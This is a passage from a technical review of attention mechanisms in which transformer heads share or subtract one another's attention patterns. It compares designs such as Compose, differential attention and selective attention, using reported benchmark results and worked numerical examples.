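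The restriction applies to each pair separately, so another pair can use entirely different patterns. With 32 heads, each use of Compose needs 160 numbers from each token, instead of the 1,024 a full map would need. In a layer with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the input-dependent branches add about 2.7 million parameters, or 1.3% of the layer.

### How much the input-dependent part adds

Xiao and colleagues tested the branches separately in a decoder-only model with 405 million parameters and 16 heads per layer, which they trained on 7 billion tokens. The baseline uses the rotary position encodings and gated MLPs of the LLaMA models.

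| Mixing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 11.68 |
| Fixed maps only, as in talking-heads attention | 11.17 |
| Low-rank branches only | 10.95 |
| Gates only | 11.31 |
| Low-rank branches and gates (final design) | 10.83 |
| All five branches | 10.79 |
| Scores only | 11.54 |
| Weights only | 11.05 |

The fixed map alone achieves 0.51 of the final design's 0.85 improvement over a standard layer and is much simpler, though Xiao and colleagues stress how much the input-dependent branches improve on it. The gates alone achieve 0.37 without any interaction between heads. So a good part of the full design's improvement does not require input-dependent sharing. The components' separate gains overlap heavily, since they add up to much more than the total.

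The fixed-map result also shows that fixed mixing helps a decoder-only model, a question the T5 experiments left open. As in T5, mixing the weights helps more than mixing the scores, and here the difference is large. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the weights act more directly on the layer's output. Another likely reason is that only a map applied after the softmax can make a weight negative or change how much a head writes in total.

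Some of the smaller differences are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how much repeated runs vary. Perplexity was 10.87 with rank 1, 10.83 with rank 2 and 10.89 with a higher rank. Using only the query's branches gave 10.89 and using only the key's gave 10.91, so either half alone provides nearly all the benefit.

Xiao and colleagues fitted a line to the baseline's losses at three sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to estimate how much computation the baseline would need to match their models. To match the 834-million-parameter model, it would need 1.67 times as much with the LLaMA-style architecture and 1.87 times as much with an older one. The advantage in training time is smaller. The smallest model whose speed they measured, with 2.8 billion parameters, trained at 74.5% of the baseline's speed. At that speed, the factor of 1.67 falls to about 1.24. It probably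 falls further for smaller models, because the measured slowdown increased as model size decreased.

### The comparison with Pythia

In the largest test, Xiao and colleagues compared two new models, called DCPythia, with Pythia, a public suite of language models. They trained the new models on the same 300 billion tokens as Pythia, with nearly the same settings.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy, no examples | Average accuracy, five examples |
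|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.29 | 55.1% | 56.4% |
| DCPythia-6.9B | 5.95 | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| Pythia-12B | 6.01 | 56.5% | 57.2% |

The smaller mixed model slightly outperforms a standard one with 1.7 times as many parameters. It also outperforms Pythia-6.9B on synthetic tasks that require a model to combine one head's attention with another head's OV circuit. These maps improve downstream accuracy as well as perplexity, unlike the input-dependent maps in T5.

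Besides mixing, the 6.9B DCPythia has two features that the 6.9B Pythia lacks. It normalises its queries and keys before taking their dot product, which Xiao and colleagues added to keep training stable, and every second layer can attend only to a window of 256 tokens. The paper mentions the normalisation as an exception to the matched settings, but it mentions only in a footnote to the section on speed that the baselines lack windows.

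The windows may account for part of the final 0.34 gap in perplexity. When Xiao and colleagues trained DCPythia-6.9B for about a tenth of the usual steps, perplexity was 8.17 with windows in half the layers and 8.00 with windows in three quarters of them. Windows therefore affect perplexity at this size, but the 0.17 difference comes from early in training and does not translate directly into a share of the final gap. In the 405M model the same change moved perplexity by only 0.05, which suggests that the windows matter less to the ablation than to the Pythia comparison. The missing control is a Pythia with windows and normalisation but no mixing.

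In the short runs, dropping the key's branches lowered DCPythia-6.9B's perplexity from 8.17 to 7.98, whereas it had slightly raised the 405M model's. Either the key's branches hurt a large model early in training, or perplexity at this size varies from run to run by about as much as these effects.

### Adding mixing to a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so adding mixing to an existing one would be convenient. Xiao and colleagues tried this with a LLaMA-style model of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it normally, inserted Compose, and continued training for a tenth as many steps. The model did not improve significantly.

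They offer an explanation based on their own measurements. Mixing matters most in the lower layers, but those layers receive small gradients during fine-tuning and barely change. The heads of a standard model also differ a good deal from those of a model trained with mixing. If the explanation is right, most of the benefit comes from heads developing differently because they can share, and little from connecting heads that were trained without mixing. This was a single failed attempt at one model size, so a longer run or a higher learning rate in the lower layers might still have worked.

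### Tests by other groups

In *Multi-Token Attention* (2025), Golovneva, Wang and colleagues at Meta ran the closest large test of fixed mixing, training models of 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens. Their heads mix only in pairs, through a fixed 2 × 2 map after the softmax. The models also normalise each head's output and, in a quarter of the layers, use a convolution that lets neighbouring tokens affect each other's scores.

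The full design lowered perplexity by 1.4%, from 11.25 to 11.09. Without head mixing, the other two parts lowered it only to 11.23, so nearly all of the gain depends on head mixing. Fixed maps gained 4.4% in the 405M ablation, but that smaller model mixed all 16 heads of a layer, both before and after the softmax. Moving the head mixing from after the softmax to before it changed perplexity by just 0.01, whereas the two earlier papers found a clear advantage for mixing weights over mixing scores.

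*Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* (2026) reran talking-heads attention and the Compose design at small scale as baselines for its own method. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, Compose lowered the loss from 1.07 to 1.05 on one text collection, from 1.06 to 1.05 on a second and from 1.09 to 1.08 on a mixture of the two. These reductions of 1 to 2% are smaller than the reduction of about 3% in the 405M ablation. On two text-generation datasets, both designs clearly beat standard attention in likelihood. On image generation, both did slightly worse than standard attention, but none of the models in that test produced realistic images, so the ranking means little.

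The findings conflict most on image classification. Xiao and colleagues added Compose to a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The 2026 paper trained a model of the same size for longer.

| Test | Training | Standard | Compose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 90 epochs | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Original paper | 300 epochs | 79.8% | 80.1% |
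| 2026 rerun | 100 epochs | 69.02% | 67.90% |
| 2026 rerun | 500 epochs | 79.51% | 81.70% |

In the original test, Compose helps early in training, but the advantage almost vanishes later. In the rerun, it hurts early and helps late. Differences in training settings could explain the disagreement, but the two results can't both reflect a general effect of mixing on how fast a model learns. The rerun comes from researchers with a competing method, who had less reason to tune the older one well.

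### Why mixing is slow

Talking-heads attention adds $n\,m\,h\,(h_k + h_v)$ multiplications for $n$ queries and $m$ keys. For 12 heads and 512 tokens, that adds about 75 million to the attention layer's 1.6 billion, or 5%, but each training step of the whole model took 20% longer. The gap is wider for the Compose design, which adds an estimated 1.9% to the arithmetic at 6.9 billion parameters but trained at 83.1% of the baseline's speed.

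Shazeer and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the tiny size of a composition map, since accelerators are built for multiplying large matrices. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to memory traffic. In a layer with 32 heads and 2,048 tokens, the attention tables hold 134 million numbers, while the layer's queries, keys and values together hold 25 million. Every separate operation on the tables has to read all 134 million numbers from the chip's main memory and write them back, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

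Standard attention avoids this with fused kernels, programs that carry out several steps at once without storing the results in between. The best known, FlashAttention, processes a head's table in small tiles and never writes the whole table to main memory. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that such kernels typically process heads independently. Mixing, however, needs every head's number for the same pair at the same time. Mixing after the softmax is harder still, because a head's weights are not final until the kernel has processed the whole row.

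With a fixed map, ordinary attention kernels can get around this by applying each head's pattern to the values of every head and combining the results afterwards. This gives the right answer, but it multiplies the work of applying patterns to values by the number of heads that mix, which is only 2 when heads mix in pairs.

The Compose design trained at 74.5% of the baseline's speed at 2.8 billion parameters and 89.2% at 33 billion, so the slowdown shrank as models grew. These figures somewhat overstate its relative speed, because it used attention windows in the training test and the baseline did not. For text generation, Xiao and colleagues also compared it with a baseline that had the same windows, and it ran at 81 to 90% of that baseline's speed.

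Golovneva and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. Their model processed 11,500 tokens per second in training, against 54,300 for the standard model, and used 59.1 GB of memory instead of 17.5 GB. Their code was unoptimised and included the convolution, while the standard model ran on optimised kernels. The difference therefore reflects the loss of those kernels and is a poor measure of how much time and memory mixing itself takes.

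### Ways to cut the cost

Mixing less can reduce the added computation. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the query's branches and used windowed attention in three quarters of the layers, training speed at 6.9 billion parameters rose from 83.1% to 92.5% of the baseline's. In the 405M model, the same changes raised perplexity from 10.83 to 10.92, still well below the 11.68 without mixing. They also tried mixing only within groups of heads and saw little difference in quality. This is useful for large models, which often spread a layer's heads over several chips, because mixing only among the heads on one chip avoids exchanging attention tables between chips.

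A more radical option is to shrink the tables, as Kang, Yang and Ryu (2024) do for images in *Interactive Multi-Head Self-Attention with Linear Complexity*. They average neighbouring queries and keys into a small number of landmarks, $L$, and replace the $N \times N$ attention table with the product of two thin ones. One relates all $N$ queries to the landmark keys, and the other relates the landmark queries to all $N$ keys. Fixed maps then mix the heads in each thin table, before and after its softmax. This reduces the computation for mixing from the order of $N^2 H^2$ to $2NLH^2$, which is 32 times less with 3,136 image patches and 49 landmarks.

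On ImageNet, a small vision transformer with this design reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for one with standard attention, which used slightly more computation. Kang and colleagues tested only vision models. The method is a problem for language models because a landmark that averages neighbouring tokens can include later ones, which the model must not see when it predicts the next token.

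Xiao and colleagues leave faster kernels for their design to future work, as do Golovneva and colleagues. *Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) mixes the heads' queries, keys and values before attention begins, so it can use FlashAttention unchanged.

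## Mutual excitation and mutual inhibition

The simplest interaction that runs in both directions involves two heads. With a composition map, the layer gives heads 1 and 2 the tables

$$A'_1 = C_{11}A_1 + C_{12}A_2, \qquad A'_2 = C_{21}A_1 + C_{22}A_2$$

The two heads excite each other if $C_{12}$ and $C_{21}$ are both positive, and inhibit each other if both are negative. The two entries don't have to be equal. If one is zero, the influence runs one way only. If they have opposite signs, one head adds to the other, which subtracts from it in return, and this counts as neither mutual excitation nor mutual inhibition. Neither definition uses the diagonal entries, which do the gating.

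Both sums use the original tables $A_1$ and $A_2$, so the change head 1 causes in head 2 doesn't feed back into head 1, even though the interaction is called "mutual".

By this definition, an ordinary transformer has no mutual excitation or inhibition. Heads in the same layer don't use each other's attention, and heads in earlier layers can affect those in later layers but not the reverse. The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small, for example, lower the Name Movers' attention to the wrong name, but the Name Movers cannot affect them in return.

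### A worked example

Suppose head 1 gives three tokens scores of (2, 0, 0) and head 2 gives them (0, 2, 0). Without mixing, head 1 puts most of its attention on token 1 and head 2 on token 2. Now set both diagonal entries to 1 and both off-diagonal entries to 0.5 or −0.5. Head 1's weights become:

| Off-diagonal entries | Mixing scores | Mixing weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mixing) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
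| +0.5 (excitation) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.84, 0.50, 0.16 |
| −0.5 (inhibition) | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.73, −0.29, 0.05 |

Head 2's weights are the same with tokens 1 and 2 swapped.

When the layer mixes scores, excitation gives head 1 the scores (2, 1, 0). Head 1 then reads more from token 2 but less from token 1, because its weights have to sum to 1. Inhibition gives it the scores (2, −1, 0), so it reads almost nothing from token 2 and slightly more from the other two.

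Excitation of scores therefore moves head 1's attention towards the tokens that head 2 scores highest, rather than raising it for every token. Only the differences between head 2's scores matter. If they were (−2, 0, −2) instead of (0, 2, 0), head 1 would have the same weights, because adding a constant to a whole row of scores doesn't change the softmax output.

When the layer mixes weights, excitation raises every weight, since none was negative before mixing. Head 1 reads about as much from token 1 as before and nearly five times as much from token 2. Its weights now sum to 1.5, so it also writes more in total.

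Strong enough inhibition can make a head's attention weight on a token negative. An off-diagonal entry of about −0.14 would bring head 1's weight on token 2 to zero, so the head would ignore that token. At −0.5, the weight is −0.29, and head 1 subtracts what it would normally write for the token. If head 1's OV circuit turns "apple" into "fruit" and token 2 is "apple", head 1 makes "fruit" less likely.

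With both diagonal entries equal to 1 and both off-diagonal entries equal to $c$, the effect on the pair has a simple form:

$$A'_1 + A'_2 = (1+c)(A_1 + A_2), \qquad A'_1 - A'_2 = (1-c)(A_1 - A_2)$$

Excitation strengthens what the two tables have in common and shrinks the difference between them, while inhibition does the reverse. In the example, the two heads' original weights on token 1 differ by 0.68. Excitation reduces this difference to 0.34, and inhibition increases it to 1.02. At $c = 1$ the two heads would have identical tables.

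### What the two relations are for, and how gating differs

Xiao and colleagues suggest that mutual excitation helps when two heads should be active together, and that mutual inhibition helps in the opposite case. They offer this hypothesis to explain simplified maps they drew themselves. A standard head's weights sum to 1 for every query, so a head can be more or less "active" only towards a particular token.

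They describe gating as useful when a head is helpful or harmful in a particular context. If a gate multiplied head 1's weights in the worked example by 1.5, they would become (1.18, 0.16, 0.16). Their total would be 1.5, as with excitation, but head 1 would still read seven times as much from token 1 as from token 2. Telling gating from excitation therefore requires comparing the proportions as well as the totals.

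If two heads have the same pattern ($A_1 = A_2$), you can't tell even from the proportions whether head 2 contributes to head 1 or head 1 is just scaled up, because adding half of head 2's table to head 1's is the same as multiplying head 1's table by 1.5. Gates that depend on the input can also make two heads strong or weak on the same queries when neither contributes to the other.

### Differential attention

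The best-known design that subtracts one attention pattern from another comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024). Each of its heads has two sets of queries and keys but only one set of values:

$$\text{DiffAttn}(X) = \left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

Each row of $Q_1$, $K_1$ and the other matrices is the vector of one token. All heads in a layer share a learned scalar $\lambda$, which starts at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in deep layers. Because each head has two patterns and values twice as long as usual, the model has half as many heads as a standard one of the same size.

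The argument for subtracting is that a standard head spreads a little attention over many irrelevant tokens, and in a long text these small amounts can add up to more than the attention on the relevant ones. If both patterns contain the same unwanted attention, subtraction removes it. For example, if the signal pattern is (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the noise pattern is 0.2 for every token, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the result is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). A softmax alone can't produce an exact zero, and comes close only when scores differ greatly.

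The formula doesn't guarantee that the noise pattern contains only noise. It also allows a negative $\lambda$, which would turn the subtraction into excitation. Whether the subtraction removes noise therefore depends on what the model learns in training.

#### Results

The models in *Differential Transformer* ranged from 830 million to 13.1 billion parameters. According to curves fitted to their losses, a differential model of 6.8 billion parameters matches a standard one of 11 billion. At 3 billion parameters, a differential model trained on 160 billion tokens matches a standard one trained on 251 billion.

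The advantage was larger in retrieval. In one test, a text of about 4,000 tokens contained six sentences that each assigned a number to a city, and the model had to recall two of the numbers. Accuracy was 85% with differential attention and 55% without. When the answer was at the end of the text, differential attention raised the share of attention on it from 0.09 to 0.40.

The differential model also made fewer unsupported claims in summaries and answers, with gains of 7 to 19 percentage points on six datasets. GPT-4o judged only 100 outputs for each figure. Most of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, although the differential model did better on all six datasets.

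An ablation at 1.4 billion parameters shows how much depends on the rest of the design, in particular on a step that rescales each head's output to a standard size:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.087 |
| Standard, with rescaled head outputs | 3.086 |
| Differential | 3.062 |
| Differential, without rescaled head outputs | 3.122 |

Rescaling doesn't help the standard model, so it can't explain the improvement by itself. But without rescaling, the differential model performs worse than the standard one, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

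#### Does it work by cancelling noise?

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, tested the noise-cancelling account on a differential model they trained. The two patterns in a head were very similar overall but less similar on the 5% of tokens with the most attention. The account predicts this, because subtracting one pattern from the other then removes mostly what they share.

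Except in the lowest layers, however, the differential model had fewer weights close to zero than a standard model, and a substantial fraction of its weights were negative. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model gains partly from being able to mark a token as negatively relevant. In sentences of the Mary-and-John type, for example, it put negative weight on the wrong name. The finding of fewer near-zero weights conflicts with the original paper, which describes differential attention as sparse, but the original weights were not public, so the two papers describe different models.

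They also found that the heads' patterns differed more from one another than in a standard model. This is plausibly because many heads attend to the same uninformative tokens, so removing that attention leaves their patterns with less in common.

Kong and colleagues developed DEX to bring these benefits to existing models. It subtracts a learned projection of a head's output from that output: $O' = O - \lambda f_D(O)$. After further training with DEX on 887 million tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 64.2. The best of six other training methods reached 61.9 on the same data. However, two benchmarks account for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained, and the score on one of them, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 37.5 to 63.5.

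DEX is weak evidence about inhibition because it has no second attention pattern. The projection can also be absorbed into the output matrix after training if it is purely linear, as its description suggests. The finished model is then a standard transformer with different weights, so the gain must come from how DEX trains them.

#### Later versions

Later designs disagree about how the two patterns should relate:

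- Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Shared DIFF Transformer*, build both patterns from one shared matrix plus a small separate adjustment for each. They argue that two independent patterns waste parameters and extract noise unreliably.
- *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) uses fewer noise patterns than signal patterns and subtracts each noise pattern from several signal patterns. This is one-to-many sharing with a negative sign.
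- *NDT* (2026), short for Non-Differential Transformer, adds the patterns instead, on the hypothesis that they should specialise in different aspects of the text and complement each other. It applies this only to sentiment analysis, which is little evidence about language modelling.

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with twice as many query heads as a standard model but the same number of key and value heads. The model subtracts one head's output from that of another head that shares its keys and values. It computes a separate $\lambda$ for each token and head and keeps it between 0 and 1, so the operation is always a subtraction.

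They also removed the rescaling of head outputs, which had made large training runs unstable. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens writes a very small vector, and rescaling magnified it about 90 times. After a trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 below that of a standard transformer. They published these preliminary results in January 2026, while the experiments were still running.

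In one of their ablations, subtracting two heads with different keys and values raised the loss and made training unstable. Sharing values matters because equal weights on a token cancel only if they multiply the same value. Otherwise, the subtraction leaves the difference between the two values.

#### Is one-way subtraction inhibition?

A differential head has a single row in the composition map, $(1, -\lambda)$. The noise pattern inhibits the signal pattern, but the signal pattern has no effect on the noise pattern, which no head uses as its final pattern. Inhibition is therefore one-way in differential attention, as it is in selective attention, where one head lowers the scores that all heads in its layer give to certain tokens.

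Whether this counts as "inhibition" depends partly on how the computation is described. With a fixed $\lambda$ and no rescaling, two standard heads could do the same computation if they had the same value matrix and output matrices of $W_O$ and $-\lambda W_O$. Each would attend as usual, and their outputs would partly cancel. Ye and colleagues make this point for $\lambda = 1$, but assume that training would rarely produce such a solution because two sets of parameters would have to become exact negatives. Building the subtraction in also uses about a quarter fewer attention parameters. Fixed output matrices can't fully reproduce their version, because its $\lambda$ changes from token to token.

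Some of the benefit may come from gating. When the two patterns are equal, the subtraction gives $(1-\lambda)A_1$, which scales down the head's output. A standard head can't do this through its attention weights, because they must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant. Ye and colleagues observe that letting a head's output shrink to zero is particularly important, and that other recent designs achieve this with a gate or an extra term in the softmax. The ablations they describe don't include a model with the gate but no second pattern, which would be needed to separate the effect of gating from that of subtracting a different pattern.

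### Positive and negative heads in linear regression

Training can produce opposing heads without built-in subtraction. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention layer, with no MLP, to infer a linear rule from examples. Each input contained 40 pairs $(x_\ell, y_\ell)$, where $x_\ell$ is a vector of five random numbers and $y_\ell$ is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The weights changed from one input to the next. The model had to predict the matching $y_q$ for a new vector $x_q$.

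After training, two numbers described each head's behaviour. The head scores example $\ell$ by its similarity to the new vector $x_q$, multiplied by $\omega$, which gives $\omega\, x_\ell \cdot x_q$. It then multiplies the attention-weighted average of the $y$ values by $\mu$. In every head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ had the same sign. Heads with positive values attend more to examples that resemble $x_q$ and add their $y$ values, while heads with negative values attend more to examples that point away from $x_q$ and subtract theirs. Both behaviours suit a linear rule, because reversing $x$ reverses $y$.

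With two heads, one learned $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other learned the same values with minus signs. Write $\gamma$ for the size of $\omega$, $s_\ell = \gamma\, x_\ell \cdot x_q$ for the positive head's scores, and $L$ for the number of examples. The prediction is

$$\hat y_q = \mu \sum_{\ell} y_\ell \left( \frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}} - \frac{e^{-s_\ell}}{\sum_m e^{-s_m}} \right)$$

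If the scores are small and average out to about zero, both denominators are close to $L$. The bracket is then about $(e^{s_\ell} - e^{-s_\ell})/L$. For small $s$, $e^s \approx 1 + s$ and $e^{-s} \approx 1 - s$, so the difference is about $2s$. The constant 1 cancels, and so do all the even powers of $s$ in the full expansion. This leaves

$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{L} \sum_\ell y_\ell \, (x_\ell \cdot x_q)$$

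which is linear in $x_q$. It is also the prediction one gets by starting with a rule whose weights are all zero and taking one step of gradient descent on the examples, with step size $2\mu\gamma$. When the scores don't average out to zero, the two softmaxes also subtract the mean of the examples from each $x_\ell$.

The approximation is good at the model's typical scores of around 0.3, where $e^s - e^{-s}$ is 0.609 and $2s$ is 0.6. At a score of 1, the values would be 2.35 and 2. The trained heads give a step size of 0.887, close to the theoretical optimum of about 0.879 for this amount of data and noise.

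A single head can't cancel the constant. When He and colleagues trained a one-head model, it learned a larger $\omega$ of about 0.52 and predicted a weighted average of the $y$ values of similar examples. Its error was higher than the two-head model's, but models with more than two heads did no better than the two-head model. In one four-head model, one head was positive, two shared the negative role, and one had almost no effect. Together, the four heads made nearly the same predictions as the two-head model.

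These roles emerged early in training, from random starting weights. According to the analysis, they balance because training reduces the error that arises when the heads' $\mu$ values don't sum to zero. In that case, the prediction includes a multiple of the average $y$, which is mostly noise for this task. Opposing pairs also appeared when the researchers replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions that are roughly linear near zero, and when the numbers in $x$ were correlated.

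The positive and negative heads do not inhibit each other in the sense defined above, because the layer has no mixing and only their outputs combine. Without the negative head, the positive head would contribute half of the linear prediction plus about 3.5 times the average $y$. Some heads in language models also counteract others through their outputs, for example by suppressing a word that earlier parts of the model were about to copy.

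The pair is equivalent to one differential head with $\lambda = 1$, whose noise pattern comes from the same scores with their signs reversed. Ordinary training can therefore find the solution that Ye and colleagues assume is hard to learn, at least in a one-layer model where each head reduces to two numbers. It is still unclear how often this happens in a model with large value and output matrices.

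### Heads that compete for a shared total

Inhibition can also work by division. In a standard layer each head has its own softmax, so only tokens compete for attention. If all heads share one denominator, the heads compete with each other as well. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed such a design, which they call Bayes-softmax. If $s_\ell^h$ is head $h$'s score for token $\ell$ and $b_h$ is a learned bias, the weight is

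$$A_\ell^h = \frac{e^{s_\ell^h + b_h}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\sum_{m} e^{s_m^{h'} + b_{h'}}}$$

The weights of all $H$ heads sum to $H$, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. Suppose head 1 gives three tokens scores of (4, 0, 0), head 2 gives them (0, 0, 0), and the biases are zero. Only head 1 scores one token above the others.

| | Head 1's share of the total | Head 2's share of the total | Average weights |
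|---|---|---|---|
| Separate softmaxes | 50% | 50% | 0.65, 0.18, 0.18 |
| Shared denominator | 95% | 5% | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 |

With separate softmaxes, head 2's attention weights must sum to one, so half of the layer's total attention comes from a head with no relevant target. With the shared denominator, head 1's high score reduces head 2's attention to nearly zero.

This influence is mutual, since raising any score in one head lowers every weight in the other by the same factor, which leaves the proportions among that head's weights unchanged. No composition map describes it, because nothing from one head's pattern enters another's. It has the form of a gate, but other heads' scores set the gate, so it lies between gating and mutual inhibition as defined here.

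#### When competition is the best solution

Sagitova and colleagues studied a task in which one token in a sequence contains a signal and the others contain only noise. Each sequence's signal is a different combination of the same few hidden directions. The attention layer has to output the token that contains the signal. Each head scores tokens by their dot product with one learned vector.

If the number of possible signals is finite, the best method follows from Bayes' rule. For each token, it adds up how well the token matches each possible signal, weighted by how common that signal is, and then divides by the total of these sums over all tokens. A layer with a shared denominator does exactly this if it has one head for each possible signal and suitable biases, so it reaches the lowest possible error.

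Separate softmaxes can't do this in general. Suppose a signal can also appear with its sign reversed. A head that matches the signal gives its lowest score to the reversed version, so when only the reversed version is present, the head spreads its attention over noise. The paper proves that the error then can't fall to zero, however strong the signal is. Giving each head a fixed output weight doesn't solve the problem, because the head that should be off changes from one sequence to the next.

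The analysis also separates competition between heads from a head's ability to turn itself off. A variant called softmax-1 adds a constant to each head's own denominator, so a head with only low scores writes little, whatever the other heads do. With this change, the error does go to zero as the signal becomes very strong, but at moderate strengths the shared denominator still had a lower error in the numerical results. Letting each head turn itself off therefore recovers much of the benefit in this task, and competition also favours whichever head matches best.

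Competition also changed what the heads learned. With separate softmaxes, each head tended to learn a mixture of several hidden directions, whereas with a shared denominator each tended to learn one. Similarly, when the signals were images of handwritten digits, the shared denominator produced heads with recognisable single digits, while the standard softmax produced blends of digits. Both softmax-1 and the shared denominator gave lower errors than the standard softmax.

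The task leaves out much of what a transformer can use to limit a head's effect. The layer copies whole tokens, and signal and noise occupy the same space, so no value matrix could filter out the noise. In a real model, a head's OV circuit can write almost nothing for irrelevant tokens, and later layers can ignore what it writes. Sagitova and colleagues point out that the harm from unneeded heads depends on the task, and that for in-context linear regression there is none once there is enough data. They did not test the shared denominator in a language model, where its advantage could be much smaller.

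## One head's attention pattern used by many heads

A model may need to do several things with one earlier token, such as repeating the word and naming its category. One-to-many sharing lets one head find the token while several heads each write something different about it. This sharing appears in the composition map as a column with several large entries.

Take a layer with three heads and a text of two tokens, "the" and "apple". Head 1 attends to "apple" but writes nothing useful about it. Head 2 copies words, and at full attention it would add 4 to the logit of "apple". Head 3 names categories, and at full attention it would add 4 to the logit of "fruit". The layer mixes attention weights with the map

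$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0 & 0.25 \end{bmatrix}$$

| Head | Weight on "apple" before mixing | Weight after mixing | Effect on its logit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the token) | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |
| 2 (copies the word) | 0.20 | 0.65 | "apple": +0.80, then +2.60 |
| 3 (names the category) | 0.04 | 0.61 | "fruit": +0.16, then +2.44 |

Sharing scores would help less here. If the layer added head 1's scores to those of heads 2 and 3, those two heads' weights on "apple" would rise to only 0.50 and 0.14, because the sums would still include their own low scores for "apple".

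Since this map is fixed, head 1 could do the copying and categorising itself if its OV circuit had a high enough rank. If each value vector has 64 dimensions, one head's OV circuit has rank at most 64, while the sum of all three heads' circuits can have rank up to 192. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this higher rank lets heads move more information between tokens. An input-dependent map is more flexible because it can send head 1's pattern to the copying head in one context and to the category head in another.

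### Selective attention

In *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) used one head to lower the attention that every head in its layer gives to certain tokens. They wanted a token to be able to mark an earlier one as no longer needed, which a standard layer doesn't allow because each token controls only its own attention.

1. Take the scores of one ordinary head. Its score $s_{kj}$ measures how strongly token $k$ attends to token $j$.
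2. Replace negative scores with zero. Do the same for every score on the marker that starts the text and for every score a token gives itself. Call the result $S_{kj}$.
3. For each pair of a reading token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, add up the scores that $j$ received from tokens before $i$: $F_{ij} = \sum_{k<i} S_{kj}$.
4. Subtract $F_{ij}$ from every head's score for that pair, then apply the softmax as usual.

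The selected head also attends normally, so the method adds no parameters. The method reuses that head's scores because a token often stops being useful once another token has attended to it. Leviathan and colleagues also trained a separate function to choose which tokens to mask, and it did no better.

In the text "y=7; x=1; x=3; z=5; x=?", the answer is 3. Suppose that at "x=3", the selected head gives "x=1" a score of 4. At the question mark, another head scores both assignments to x at 2, so without masking it would weight them equally. Masking subtracts 4 from the score of "x=1", which lowers it to −2 and reduces its share of the attention on the two from 50% to 2%. Masking also lowers the score of "x=1" in every other head in the layer.

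Small models trained on this task all reached 100% accuracy, with or without masking. When the researchers restricted the variables to two possible values, the standard model's accuracy fell to 70%, while the selective model's stayed at 100%.

A column of −1s in a composition map nearly describes selective attention. However, selective attention uses only positive scores and adds them up over earlier reading tokens, whereas a composition map combines only the heads' scores for the same pair of tokens.

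#### Results

In a model with 98 million parameters, selective attention lowered log-perplexity on web text from 2.682 to 2.637, a reduction of about 4% in perplexity. Standard models needed roughly twice as many heads and attention parameters to match models with selective attention. In tests of seven model sizes, up to 1.1 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, selective attention raised accuracy in 38 of 42 comparisons, by at most 1.7 percentage points.

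The gain almost disappeared in the decoder of T5-base, where the loss fell from 1.693 to 1.691. Shazeer and colleagues also found that mixing heads made no difference in the T5 decoder's attention to its own text.

Masking can also save memory, because the model can discard a heavily masked token. With texts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, selective models matched the standard model's perplexity with 5, 7 and 8 times less attention memory. Training with a penalty for memory use raised these factors to 16, 25 and 47. In one 12-layer model trained this way, seven layers each kept only 8 of 512 tokens, while one layer kept 168. Discarding a token removes it for every head in the layer, so these heads can evidently share one selection of tokens, at least when they have trained with it.

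How much of the improvement comes from sharing is less clear, because the ablations don't include a model in which each head masks tokens only for itself. Training does fail to converge if negative scores count. But a negative score would raise the attention a token receives from every later token in every head, and these boosts would accumulate, so we can't conclude much from this failure about milder forms of one-to-many excitation. Leviathan and colleagues also did not test models much larger than a billion parameters, or models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values but not attention patterns.

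### Many patterns from a few score tables

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Transformer with an Admixture of Attention Heads*, save computation by making a few score tables serve many heads. The layer computes $M$ "global" tables, each from its own queries and keys. It then makes the scores of $H$ "local" heads from them:

$$A_h = \sum_{k=1}^{M} C_{hk}\, Q_k K_k^\top, \qquad M < H$$

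Here $C$ has $H$ rows and only $M$ columns. With two global tables and eight local heads, each table can contribute to all eight heads. Every local head still has its own softmax and values. In a more flexible version, the tables pass through a small nonlinear network before reaching the local heads.

The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, averaged over five runs. (Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the scores; these figures are without it.)

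| Score tables | How heads use them | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One per head (standard) | 34.29 |
| 4 | One per head (standard) | 35.85 |
| 4 | Weighted sums | 34.11 |
| 2 | Weighted sums | 35.24 |
| 4 | Nonlinear mixing | 33.75 |
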